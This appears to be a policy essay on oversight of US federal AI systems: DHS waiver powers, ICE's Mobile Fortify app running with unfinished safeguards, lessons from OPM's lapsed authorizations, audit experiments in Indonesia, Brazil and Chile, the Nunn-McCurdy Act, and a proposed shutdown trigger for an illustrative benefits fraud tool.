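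A revised Homeland Security directive on AI took effect in September 2026. It gives the department's chief AI officer the much broader power to waive any of its requirements, including its outright prohibitions, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. One of those prohibitions bars improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals".

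Bowman called this "a rule that comes with its own off switch". He objected that the officer could lift a prohibition without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiration date. The revision also narrowed the chief privacy officer's role from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring that it complies with them.

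The directive does set one limit on waivers, which must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so its conditions for waiving a minimum practice should still apply. The new power matters most where the department's own directive is the only safeguard, as it may be for some of the prohibitions. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that the limit would restrain anyone. She expected that any competent chief AI officer could explain away a conflict with other policies in a written justification.

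One argument for a waiver power is that a prohibition written in advance may block something harmless or urgent. Another is that the department could rewrite its own directive anyway. But rewriting the directive is slower, more visible and applies to everyone, while a waiver can quietly excuse one program.

The change came after ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract in September for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behavior before it happens. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that AI use was subject to the applicable governance and reporting requirements, and that ICE would assess any AI in the contract for consistency with the directive. This doesn't answer the critics, because using the system would be consistent with the directive if the chief AI officer waived the prohibition.

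### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is the face recognition app that appeared in the January inventory with all its safeguards in progress. ICE officers use it to photograph people's faces, fingerprints and identity documents. The app sends the images to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which return possible matches with biographical information. ICE classified the app as high-impact, so there is no dispute over whether the minimum practices apply.

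The table compares the app's use with the state of its safeguards. Its sources are DHS's January entry *Mobile Fortify* and, for the later update, EconoTimes.

| Date | Use of the app | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2025 | Not yet operational | M-25-21 takes effect and requires an impact assessment before deployment |
| May 20, 2025 | ICE starts using it | No completed AI impact assessment |
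| January 2026 | In use for eight months | ICE lists testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safe and appeals as in progress |
| April 3, 2026 | In use for more than ten months | Deadline passes without an updated inventory |
| June 12, 2026 | In use for more than a year | ICE reports "sufficient monitoring protocols", with no results |

ICE could argue that M-25-21 gave it until April 2026 to implement all of the minimum practices. That is a fair reading for systems already running when OMB issued the memorandum. The argument is weak for an app that ICE launched 47 days later, because OMB required testing and an impact assessment before deployment. In January, ICE had not yet identified the app's potential impacts, and wrote in its entry that it would do so during the impact assessment.

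Another rule had the same problem. Homeland Security policy expects a full privacy impact assessment for mobile apps that collect biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. For Mobile Fortify, the department had completed only a privacy threshold analysis, a shorter document used to decide whether a full assessment is needed. A coalition letter from the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups (EPIC, 2025) pointed out that this analysis had found that a full assessment was required, but that ICE had not done one specifically for Mobile Fortify.

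Part of the difficulty is that two agencies share the system. The matching models come from CBP and its vendor NEC, and ICE does not own them and did not train, test or evaluate them. Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says It Could* noted that CBP had already reported sufficient monitoring in January, while ICE was still developing its own. It would be wasteful for both agencies to run the same accuracy tests, but CBP describes its matching systems mainly in terms of border crossings, airports and trusted travelers, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. A photograph taken in the street may well be harder to match than one taken at an airport counter. CBP also can't train ICE's officers or hear appeals from the people they stop.

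By June, ICE had changed its answer on monitoring to "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". The entry still gave no error rate or findings, so readers cannot tell from the inventory whether the app had become any safer. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal transparency standards.

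Under M-25-21, ICE should have stopped using the app on April 3 unless it had completed the safeguards or obtained a waiver. It kept using the app, and the public record does not show that it had done either. A staff shortage may explain some of the delay, but the January entry shows that Mobile Fortify had its security authorization, so ICE had found people to complete that process while the AI impact assessment remained unfinished.

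## Why officials keep a non-compliant system running

Officials lose the benefits of a non-compliant AI system as soon as they switch it off, but they may never be penalized for leaving it on. This could explain many of the overdue safeguards in the inventories, even if everyone involved is competent and means well.

### A simple model of the choice

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. Suppose the manager who runs the benefits agency's fraud tool knows that it has no impact assessment and must decide whether to keep it for another year. The choice depends on four quantities:

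- V is the benefit the manager loses by stopping, such as faster work and credit for adopting AI.
- K is the cost of stopping, such as ending the contract and retraining staff.
- p is the probability of detection, meaning that someone with power over the manager or the agency finds the gap and acts on it.
- s is what detection would cost the manager or the agency.

A manager who stops using the tool loses V + K for certain, while one who keeps using it loses p × s on average, where p is the chance of detection. A manager who considers only these losses will stop only if p × s exceeds V + K. If V = 2, K = 3 and s = 20, stopping means losing 5, so the manager will stop only if p exceeds 5/20, or 25%. A manager who estimates p at 20% expects to lose 4 by continuing, and so keeps the tool.

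The table starts from that 20% and shows how the choice responds to different changes.

| Change | Cost of stopping (V + K) | Expected cost of continuing (p × s) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | Continue |
| Exit becomes cheaper (K = 1) | 3 | 4 | Stop |
| Detection becomes likelier (p = 30%) | 5 | 6 | Stop |
| Authorization expires unless a named official renews it (p = 60%) | 5 | 12 | Stop |
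| Detection has few consequences (s = 2) | 5 | 0.4 | Continue |
| Staff cuts make the tool harder to do without (V = 4, K = 5) | 9 | 4 | Continue |
| The tool wrongly flags twice as many people | 5 | 4 | Continue |

If an authorization expires by default, the tool is shut off unless someone renews it. To keep it running, the manager has to sign a renewal for a tool with no assessment, which makes the missing assessment easier to detect and harder to blame on anyone else. The table is based on the assumption that this triples the chance of detection, but the increase would be much smaller if renewal were a formality.

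The last row shows that the manager's calculation may leave out harm to the public. The agency refuses 290 honest applicants each month, and the harm to them is not part of V, K or s. It affects the calculation only if their complaints make detection more likely or a scandal makes the consequences of detection worse. Many officials care about the people they serve and would count this harm anyway, but these incentives don't make them do so.

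The manager can also finish the safeguards. If that costs less than 5, the manager will do so at a lower chance of detection than it would take to make them stop using the system. A credible threat of shutdown should therefore lead to more finished assessments than shutdowns, except where a tool is too poor to pass.

In the model, someone decides whether to keep the system running. But an agency that is muddling through, like some of the companies Crilly and colleagues studied, may keep a system running without anyone having weighed the consequences.

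### The benefits of keeping a tool

For years, officials have had reasons to show that they use AI. Three successive administrations made adoption a priority, and Brookings counted five times as many federal AI uses in 2025 as in 2023. Technologists who had expanded pilots told Brookings that they needed a supervisor who explicitly let them experiment, and White House directives often provided cover. The discontinuation requirement ought to provide the same cover to someone who wants to stop using a tool, but it comes in a memorandum that mostly urges agencies to adopt AI faster.

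Brookings also describes the federal government as risk-averse. Officials' reluctance to make a visible decision can delay a useful AI tool for years. It can also keep a bad one running after deployment, because the tool stays in use unless an official acts to stop it.

Shutting down a system can mean losing substantial benefits. Gray Barrett, a State Department official, estimated that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves users about two hours a week on average. For every 1,000 users, that would equal the working time of about 50 full-time employees. This is the department's own estimate, and nobody has suggested that StateChat lacks safeguards, but a manager who shut down a similar tool would have to explain the lost time.

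Low prices have given agencies little reason to reconsider the systems they use. Wilkinson reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had been offering its government version of Claude for $1 per user and that Google was offering Gemini for $0.47 per agency. Staff can build a lot of work around a tool that costs almost nothing, and Wilkinson wrote that agencies were contending with "dependency on promotional pricing". Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved to charging by usage, so an agency now saves money when it stops using a system, but its bill is harder to predict because a few heavy users can account for much of it.

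### What staff cuts do to the choice

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that cutbacks had left the department without the staff or contract support to do it. Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work "and then report back to us".

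Rojas wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only on networks that the agency had analyzed, isolated and continuously monitored. These limits are a reasonable way to protect a network, but they do much less for someone whose benefit claim a tool wrongly flags, because the tool can cause that harm while staying within its permissions. M-25-21 requires suitable human oversight for high-impact uses, and Rojas did not say whether he meant to include them. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event and favored keeping humans in the loop.

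Staff cuts affect almost every term in the model. They make the tool more valuable because fewer people remain to do its work, and they make stopping harder because the agency no longer has the people to return to manual processing. They also lower the chance of detection (p), since the remaining staff have less time to test tools or read logs. In the table's example of staff cuts, p would have to exceed 45% before the manager stopped using the tool, and the cuts may well have pushed it below 20%.

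Government has also hired fewer people who could do these checks. Brookings counted 318 federal job listings in 2024 that specified AI skills. From the start of 2025 until its April 2026 report, it found only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. Many of the specialists hired in the Biden administration's recruitment drive were still on probation when the cuts began, so they were easier to dismiss. Brookings could not tell how many had left.

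### Lapsed authorizations at the Office of Personnel Management

Federal systems need security authorizations, and systems that run without them are a close precedent for AI that runs without safeguards. In 2014, OPM, the government's personnel agency, was due to reauthorize 21 systems and failed to finish 11 on time. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) recorded that the agency kept all 11 running, out of 47 major systems. Two of the 11 supported more than 65% of the systems that OPM operated itself, and another two belonged to the office that ran background investigations for security clearances.

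The auditors found that systems lapsed because program offices started too late, did not budget for the contractors they needed, or ignored the agency's templates. For years, many of the people responsible for security in those offices had no background in it and did the job on top of another full-time role. One of the 11 lapsed systems belonged partly to the inspector general's own office, which used it to track audit recommendations. Its lapse suggests that ignorance of the rule was not the main problem.

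The audit said a core cause of the delays was that "there are currently no consequences". It recommended that OPM judge system owners partly on whether their systems had valid authorizations, and that OPM's director "consider shutting down" systems that lacked them. The office of OPM's chief information officer replied that staff would keep authorizations current and ensure "no interruptions to OPM's mission and operations". The agency shut down none of the systems, according to *OPM* (Esser, 2015), the congressional testimony of the official who led the audits.

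On June 4, 2015, OPM announced a breach that may have affected the personnel records of about 4 million current and former employees. The next month, officials disclosed that attackers had also taken details of about 21.5 million people who had undergone background checks, according to SecurityWeek.

Valid authorizations might not have prevented the attack. OPM's Office of the Inspector General acknowledged in its *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* (2015) that it "may have been impossible to prevent" even in the most advanced network. OPM had also learned of one breach in March 2014, eight months before the auditors suggested shutting down any systems. A system without a valid authorization is not necessarily insecure, but the auditors said the authorization process almost always finds significant problems. OPM had therefore given up a good way to learn about its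 weaknesses.

Katherine Archuleta, OPM's director, answered the criticism by saying that if OPM had shut down the systems, retirees would not have been paid and the government could not have issued new security clearances (Archuleta, 2015, *OPM Data Breach*). She added that OPM had put nearly $70 million into stronger security controls over two years, and that these improvements had led it to discover the intrusion. Management could therefore argue that it was spending its effort on security rather than paperwork.

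Archuleta applied this argument to all 11 systems, but it was weaker for some than for the payment and clearance systems. Suspending the tool for tracking audit recommendations, for example, would not have stopped any retiree's payments.

She also testified that only one of the 11 authorizations was still expired, because OPM had extended the others or granted limited ones. But in April 2015 the chief information officer had used a single memorandum to extend every authorization that had expired or would expire through September 2016, on the grounds that OPM was moving its systems to new infrastructure and would have to authorize them again there. The auditors expected the move to take at least five years and warned that up to 23 systems could go without a thorough assessment. They rejected the agency's description of the extension as "risk-based" because nobody had assessed the risks.

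A default expiry date does little if one memorandum can renew every authorization. OPM later rushed to complete its overdue authorizations, but the assessors lacked enough accurate information to make valid decisions about risk, according to an audit quoted in GovConWire's *2 years after massive data breach OPM still has IT vulnerabilities* (2017).

Detection (p) was nearly certain at OPM, because the law required a yearly evaluation and the auditors published their findings. But the penalty (s) for a missing authorization was close to zero. In the model, at p = 100% and s = 2, an official still loses less by continuing than by stopping. Raising the chance that an auditor finds a gap will not change much if the finding has no consequences for anyone.

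Archuleta faced personal consequences only after the breach. *OPM Data Breach* (2015), a House Oversight Committee hearing transcript, records the chairman recalling that she had said the day before that no one was personally responsible, and had blamed the hackers. She had also said that "the whole of government is responsible", according to PBS. She resigned in July 2015, CIO Dive reported. Other officials could easily have concluded that they might lose their jobs over a disclosed disaster but not over a lapsed authorization. Any one lapsed system is unlikely to cause a disaster, so its owner can still expect to avoid punishment for running it.

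### The order to stop using Anthropic's products

In 2026 the government showed that it could quickly order agencies to stop using AI, though for reasons unrelated to the minimum practices. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by February 27, and Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion.

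President Trump then banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. On March 6, the Defense Department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, which gave the department until September 2.

After the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, they began halting their use of Claude almost immediately, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Officials did not have to decide whether Claude was high-impact, read an impact assessment or judge whether a test was adequate. Because the order came from the president and named the company, an official who ignored it could expect to be caught and face serious consequences.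 M-25-21, by contrast, requires an agency to find its own non-compliant systems and order itself to stop using them.

Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, soon paused the government's actions against Anthropic while the case went on. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and acted arbitrarily. She struck down one of the two risk designations and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She accepted that the Defense Department was free to choose its own AI vendor. She also ruled for the government on some claims, including those against agencies that had taken no action on the ban.

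On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a law on the security of federal purchasing. The court found the designation reasonable given Anthropic's refusal, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so, based on its record in similar cases.

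By then, the ban had narrowed to the Defense Department and its supply chain. Civilian agencies had a new discounted agreement for Claude. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered it in May and July, and the Energy Department's top IT official said that "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Staff who have to give up a tool they like for reasons they don't agree with will probably start using it again as soon as they can.

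The Defense Department found it harder to stop using Anthropic's models. On September 11, nine days after the 180-day period ended, it was still moving its classified AI work off them and expected to finish by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The litigation may have contributed to the delay. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was reportedly using another Anthropic model, Mythos, during the dispute. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law expert, said the government's statements about Anthropic were contradictory.

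This shutdown was also relatively easy. Government Executive reported that Claude appeared only 25 times in the 2025 federal inventory, mostly at the State Department and Health and Human Services. That is less than 1% of the listed uses, although the inventory excludes the Defense Department and probably misses some everyday use. Agencies could also switch to another company's model and keep most of the benefit. But if the benefits agency had to stop using its fraud tool because nobody had assessed it, replacing it with another unassessed tool would not solve the problem.

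The Anthropic order undermines the excuse that agencies cannot stop using AI once they depend on it. They can stop when someone with authority orders them to, though it may take many months even with a replacement available. The order also shows why a shutdown power should not be judged by how quickly it can be used. If Lin was right, the administration used that power to punish a critic. Requiring a system to fail a test first would delay a shutdown order but make it much harder to use as punishment.

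### When stopping would cause more harm

The best reason to keep a non-compliant system running is that people need what it does. When Archuleta ran OPM, retirees needed their pensions whether or not the agency's paperwork was current. The appeals court majority in the Anthropic case worried about military operations failing because of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The judges were discussing restrictions imposed by a vendor, but a badly planned shutdown by the government could cause the same failure.

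A missing document is also weak evidence of how well a tool works, so switching off an effective medical tool because its paperwork is incomplete could lead to deaths. An official should compare the tool with what staff would do without it, not with a perfect tool.

The comparison can be difficult even for the fraud tool. Suppose the benefits agency receives 10,000 applications a month, including the 700 fraudulent ones that the tool flags correctly, and that without the tool caseworkers would have to check every application by hand. Stopping might spare most of the 290 honest people the agency now wrongly refuses each month. But if manual checks added three weeks to every decision, about 9,300 honest applicants would wait longer for money, and some would miss their rent. An official who kept the tool on for a few months while fixing it would not necessarily be putting the agency's interests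 first.

But this argument rarely justifies running the system unchanged. The agency could keep the tool but pay flagged applicants until a caseworker has checked their files, hide the score from the caseworkers who make the final decision, or flag only the most suspicious applications. Each option would reduce the harm without delaying everyone else. M-25-21 also leaves room for a planned withdrawal.

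The argument that stopping would cause harm also becomes easier to make the longer an official does nothing. Staff forget the old procedure, other systems start relying on the tool's output, and the agency eliminates the staff positions it would need to go back. OPM's inspector general had reported weaknesses in the agency's security management since 2007, so OPM had years to prepare fallbacks before anyone suggested a shutdown. An agency that cites the harm of stopping should be able to show that it has worked to reduce it.

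Even OPM's auditors only asked the director to consider shutting down a system whose risks nobody had assessed, and to formally document any decision to keep it running.

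## Audit triggers and what follows from them

Federal AI safeguards have no equivalent of the yearly evaluation that exposed OPM's lapsed authorizations. A requirement to stop using a system needs an audit trigger, meaning a date, event, measurement or random draw that starts a check. It also needs a default outcome that applies if the system fails the check and no one makes a decision.

### What can start a check

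| Trigger | Who controls the signal | How an agency can avoid it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Whoever sets the deadline | Relabel the system, or wait for a new deadline | Every system without safeguards or a waiver goes off that day |
| Random draw | Whoever runs the draw | Keep the system off the list | An inspector tests the live system and publishes the result |
| Performance threshold | Whoever measures performance, usually the agency or vendor | Measure less often, or redefine an error | The agency restricts use at once and shuts the system off if a fix comes too late |
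| Incident or complaint | People harmed, staff and journalists | Don't tell people that AI played a part | The agency preserves its logs and looks for others with the same problem |
| Significant change | The vendor, or the staff who configure the system | Call the change minor, or split it into small ones | The new version passes a test before it handles real cases |
| Expiring authorization | The official who can extend it | Extend every authorization at once, as OPM did | The system goes off unless a named official renews it on fresh evidence |

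An agency can weaken any audit trigger that depends on information it controls. If a benefits agency measures its own fraud tool's errors, it can measure them less often. Complaints are harder to suppress, but an applicant who doesn't know the tool influenced the decision will complain about the refusal, not the tool.

Random draws are hard to manipulate, but they miss most systems for years. Suppose an auditor draws 10% of high-impact systems each year. The chance that a given system is drawn within three years is only about 27% (1 − 0.9³), and it takes seven years to pass 50%. A three-year expiry date reaches every registered system within three years.

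Expiry dates require more reviews than random audits. For the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories, auditing a random 10% each year would mean about 45 audits, while a three-year expiry date would mean about 148 renewals a year. Officials with too many renewals tend to approve them without checking. Expiry dates also miss unregistered systems, some of which an auditor can find by sampling invoices or network records at random instead of the inventory.

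Random audits can still be worthwhile if the possibility of one changes how people behave. Researchers have tested this on local governments but not yet on government AI.

### Certain audits in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Javanese villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically a grant of about $8,800. Before construction began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that the central government's audit agency would definitely audit their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. Auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

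To measure the effect, Olken used a team of engineers separate from the auditors. The team dug holes in the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and surveyed prices and wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent. In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of the reported spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Villages that had already had one audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for theirs, which suggests that the threat itself caused the improvement.

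Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were usually procedural, such as a badly kept ledger, and almost never enough to prosecute anyone. Losses fell furthest, to about 6%, where the village head faced an election within two years. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check.

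An audit of AI that only looked for missing documents would probably have the same weakness. For the fraud tool, auditors could do the equivalent of digging up the road by taking a sample of refused applications and deciding them again. The experiment is less useful for predicting how agencies would respond to the threat of an audit, because village officials could comply by stealing less, whereas an agency without an impact assessment has to find people to write one. Olken also studied only one round of projects, so the results don't show whether officials would have learned to get around repeated audits.

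The same experiment tested something close to a complaint trigger. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some also received anonymous comment forms. On average, neither had much effect on missing spending. The forms seemed to reduce losses only when schools handed them out. When neighborhood heads did, the comments were more favorable. An agency that runs the complaints process for its own AI could similarly decide who hears about the process.

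Complaints and audits may also partly replace each other. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, built on Olken's experiment and found that villagers' participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but not in villages with one. People may stop monitoring spending when they think an auditor is doing it.

### Higher audit risk in Brazil

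Guaranteeing an audit is expensive, so it matters whether raising the chance of one also works. Litschig and Zamboni (2011), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, designed an experiment with Brazil's federal audit agency, which already chose municipalities to audit by public lottery. In May 2009 the agency randomly assigned 120 municipalities to a high-risk group and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later. Their yearly audit risk was therefore 25%, compared with about 5% for the rest of the country.

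Auditors examined three areas of local government in both groups:

| Area | At the usual audit risk | Effect of the higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Evidence of corruption in about 32% of purchases | Down by about 15 percentage points |
| Health care | About half of households received fewer than the required monthly visits from health workers | No effect found |
| Cash transfers to poor families | About 14% of households received the wrong amount for their income | No effect found |

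The health care estimates are imprecise. The true effect on missed visits could have been as large as 21 percentage points in either direction. Purchasing officials may also have become better at hiding some corruption instead of reducing it, though the improvement remained among violations that are hard to hide.

Litschig and Zamboni attribute the difference to what an audit can prove and what happens afterwards. Purchasing officials must document each step and can go to prison for fraud. A health worker who misses visits risks losing the job at most, and can dispute a patient's account of the missed visits. Neighbors and local administrators could check compliance with cash transfer rules fairly easily without an audit, so auditors had less wrongdoing to deter. The experiment did not vary the penalties, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

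AI safeguards include both kinds of duty. A missing impact assessment is as easy to prove as a missing purchasing document. Proving that a caseworker failed to think about a file before agreeing with the score is much harder, although logs of how long the file was open would help. Federal officials also face no stated penalty in either case. If the explanation is right, raising the audit risk for federal AI would achieve less than it did for Brazilian purchasing, unless the findings also carried consequences.

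Monitoring can also stop working if insiders control the exceptions. Litschig and Zamboni describe a program in India in which a nonprofit recorded whether nurses were at work. Absences fell at first, but after 18 months the program had no effect because its own administrators had undermined it. They also recount a study of audits in Puerto Rico, whose timing officials could predict. Audits shortly before an election reduced corruption by about 67% in the short run, but the difference had disappeared by later audits. An AI deadline could easily produce the same short-lived compliance.

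### Audits that backfired in Chile

Audits can push people away from the procedure a government wants them to use. Chile's government had been encouraging public bodies to buy through open auctions instead of choosing a supplier directly. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) found in *Distortion by Audit* that audits shifted purchases from auctions to direct contracts.

In 2011 and 2012, Chile's national comptroller used a secret score, based largely on size, to help decide which public bodies to audit. The study compared similar bodies just above and just below a cutoff in that score, rather than assigning audits at random. Those just above it were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. Being above the cutoff reduced the share of spending that went through auctions by 7 to 9 percentage points and raised the share that went through direct contracts by 6 to 8. Many bodies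 above the cutoff were not audited, so the effect of an audit itself was presumably larger, but the data are too weak to show by how much. More than half of the new direct contracts cited an emergency, a justification that regulators knew officials overused.

The auditors' checklist seems to explain this. It had 53 checks aimed mainly at auctions, but only 4 to 7 for direct contracts. When the comptroller later recorded every check in audits of 105 contracts, auctions received more than twice as many checks as direct contracts and produced twice as many violations. Formal penalties were rare, but 73% of the 213 purchasing officers who answered a survey thought the overall consequences of a violation, including damage to their careers and reputations, were at least as bad as losing 5% of a year's income. Buyers therefore had a good reason to choose direct contracts, which had fewer steps to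 get wrong.

This result probably applies to federal AI better than the other two. An agency that calls its fraud tool high-impact gives an auditor seven minimum practices to check. If the agency decides the tool is not high-impact, the auditor has at most one written determination to read. An audit program that counted missing safeguards would therefore make honest agencies look worse than evasive ones and reward agencies for moving tools out of the category.

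Gerardino and colleagues suggest several remedies that would also suit AI. Auditors could check fewer steps of the demanding procedure, look harder at the reasons given for using the easy one, or audit those who use it most more often. For AI, this would mean that many audits examine tools that agencies have classified as not high-impact or returned to pilot status.

### A presumption of termination for weapons

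None of these audits shut anything down by default. The Nunn-McCurdy Act, a 1982 US law on weapons costs, does more. It covers the Defense Department's largest programs, generally those with expected procurement costs above about $3 billion or research costs above about $500 million. It requires comparing the cost per unit, such as the cost of one missile, with the program's current and original estimates. The thresholds and deadlines below come from the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025).

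| Breach | Increase over current estimate | Increase over original estimate | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | Notice to Congress within 45 days |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | The same notice, then termination unless the secretary of defense certifies the program |

The 45 days run from the end of the quarter, or from the program office's report if it discovers the breach mid-quarter. After a critical breach, the secretary must investigate the cause and then has 60 days, counted from the due date of a cost report, to certify the program. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the certification must find that:

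- the program is essential to national security
- no cheaper alternative would meet the military's need
- the department's cost assessment director considers the new estimate reasonable
- the program has a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it
- its managers can control the cost

A program that survives must restructure to address the cause of the overrun. In most cases it also loses its latest development approval and, with narrow exceptions, cannot sign or extend contracts until it gets a new one.

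Congress added the strongest parts of the act later. At first it required only reports, expecting embarrassment to make senior officials reconsider expensive programs. *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (Schwartz and O'Connor, 2016) quotes Senator John Tower comparing this to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". According to the Department of Defense, some programs then avoided a breach by revising their cost estimates shortly before cost growth reached 15%. Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2006 by requiring that cost growth also be measured against the original estimate. It added the presumption of termination in 2009, partly because programs with chronic overruns kept surviving.

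Most have still survived. Schwartz and O'Connor count 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, of which 24 were critical. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, concludes in *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* that a breach "rarely leads to cancellation". The Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter was canceled in October 2008, when the Pentagon declined to certify it, but the presumption did not exist yet. Many programs have breached repeatedly. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* counted 74 breaches in 47 programs since 1997.

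The Sentinel missile, which is to replace the Minuteman III, shows how the process works when the Defense Department is determined to keep a program. In January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress that Sentinel's cost per unit had risen by at least 37%. On July 8 the department certified the program despite an expected total cost of about $141 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate. It also withdrew Sentinel's development approval and ordered a restructuring. GAO later found that the restructuring was still under way and the program had significant cost, schedule and design problems, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*.

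The certification may have been correct, since the overrun does not show that the country could do without the missile. But the head of the department that wanted Sentinel also judged whether it was essential. An AI rule with the same exception would have the same problem. POGO's *Amend the Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* proposes requiring Congress to approve continuing a program after a critical breach.

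The act's clearer benefits come from what it requires short of termination. The department must investigate the cause, put its reasons in writing and give up an approval it already had. M-25-21 requires none of these steps when an agency misses the deadline for its safeguards. Whether the act controls costs is less clear. Breaches fell from about six a year in 2007–2010 to about two in 2011–2015, but Schwartz and O'Connor note that budgets were tight and fewer programs were starting. They also report criticism that Congress hears of breaches too late to do much about them.

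### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check was more encouraging. The city built the AI model to select welfare applications for investigation, and hoped it would be fairer than caseworkers' judgment. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025.

Smart Check's developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, and left out nationality, gender and age. When they tested it on past cases, it still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. They reduced this gap by changing the weight of cases in the training data. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation,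 and the city ended the pilot.

The live trial found problems that the tests on past data had missed. Stopping was also easy at that point, because Amsterdam's caseworkers still knew how to handle applications without the model. The federal exemption for pilots makes little use of this advantage, because agencies can put a tool into regular use without its pilot having to pass a test.

City officials still had to choose to stop, and they had publicly promised a fair system. A less committed city could have kept adjusting the model and extending the pilot, so a rule for other agencies should not depend on that commitment.

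### A trigger for the fraud tool

The table sets out a trigger that would work for the benefits agency's fraud tool. The numbers are illustrative, but the agency should have to commit to numbers like these before the tool goes live.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Metric | The share of refusals after a flag that were wrong, based on a random monthly sample that reviewers decide again without seeing the score |
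| Threshold | More than 10% wrong, or no result within two weeks of the end of the month |
| Immediate step | Within five working days, the agency pays flagged applicants until a caseworker has decided their case without the score |
| Time limit | 60 days to find the cause, fix it and pass a test on decisions that have not yet taken effect |
| Default outcome | On day 61 the score goes off and stays off until the tool passes |
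| Exception | The head of the agency can publish one signed extension of up to 90 days |
| Expiry | The tool's authorization ends after a year, whatever the monthly results |

Of the 990 applicants the agency now refuses each month, 290 are honest, an error rate of 29%, so the tool would almost certainly fail in its first month. The 10% threshold is still lenient, because an agency that kept refusing all 700 fraudulent applications could also refuse about 77 honest people a month without crossing it. A stricter limit would protect more honest applicants but would also shut off more tools that save them time, and someone with political responsibility should make that choice.

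The expiry date is there because the metric covers only one kind of failure. A tool could have a low error rate and still lack an appeals process or a current impact assessment. The renewal would check those safeguards.

### False alarms

A good tool can fail a monthly test by chance. Suppose only 5% of its refusals are wrong. If the agency samples 20 files a month and three or more errors cross the threshold, the tool would fail in about 7.5% of months. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 61%. Larger samples make false alarms much less likely, as the table shows.

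| Files checked each month | Chance of a false alarm within a year, if 5% of refusals are wrong | Chance of an alarm in the first month, if 15% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |
| 200 | 1% | 97% |

If each file took an hour, 200 files would need a little more than one full-time reviewer. That seems affordable for a tool that affects 10,000 applicants a month, but not for every small tool. Agencies could check small tools quarterly and combine the results.

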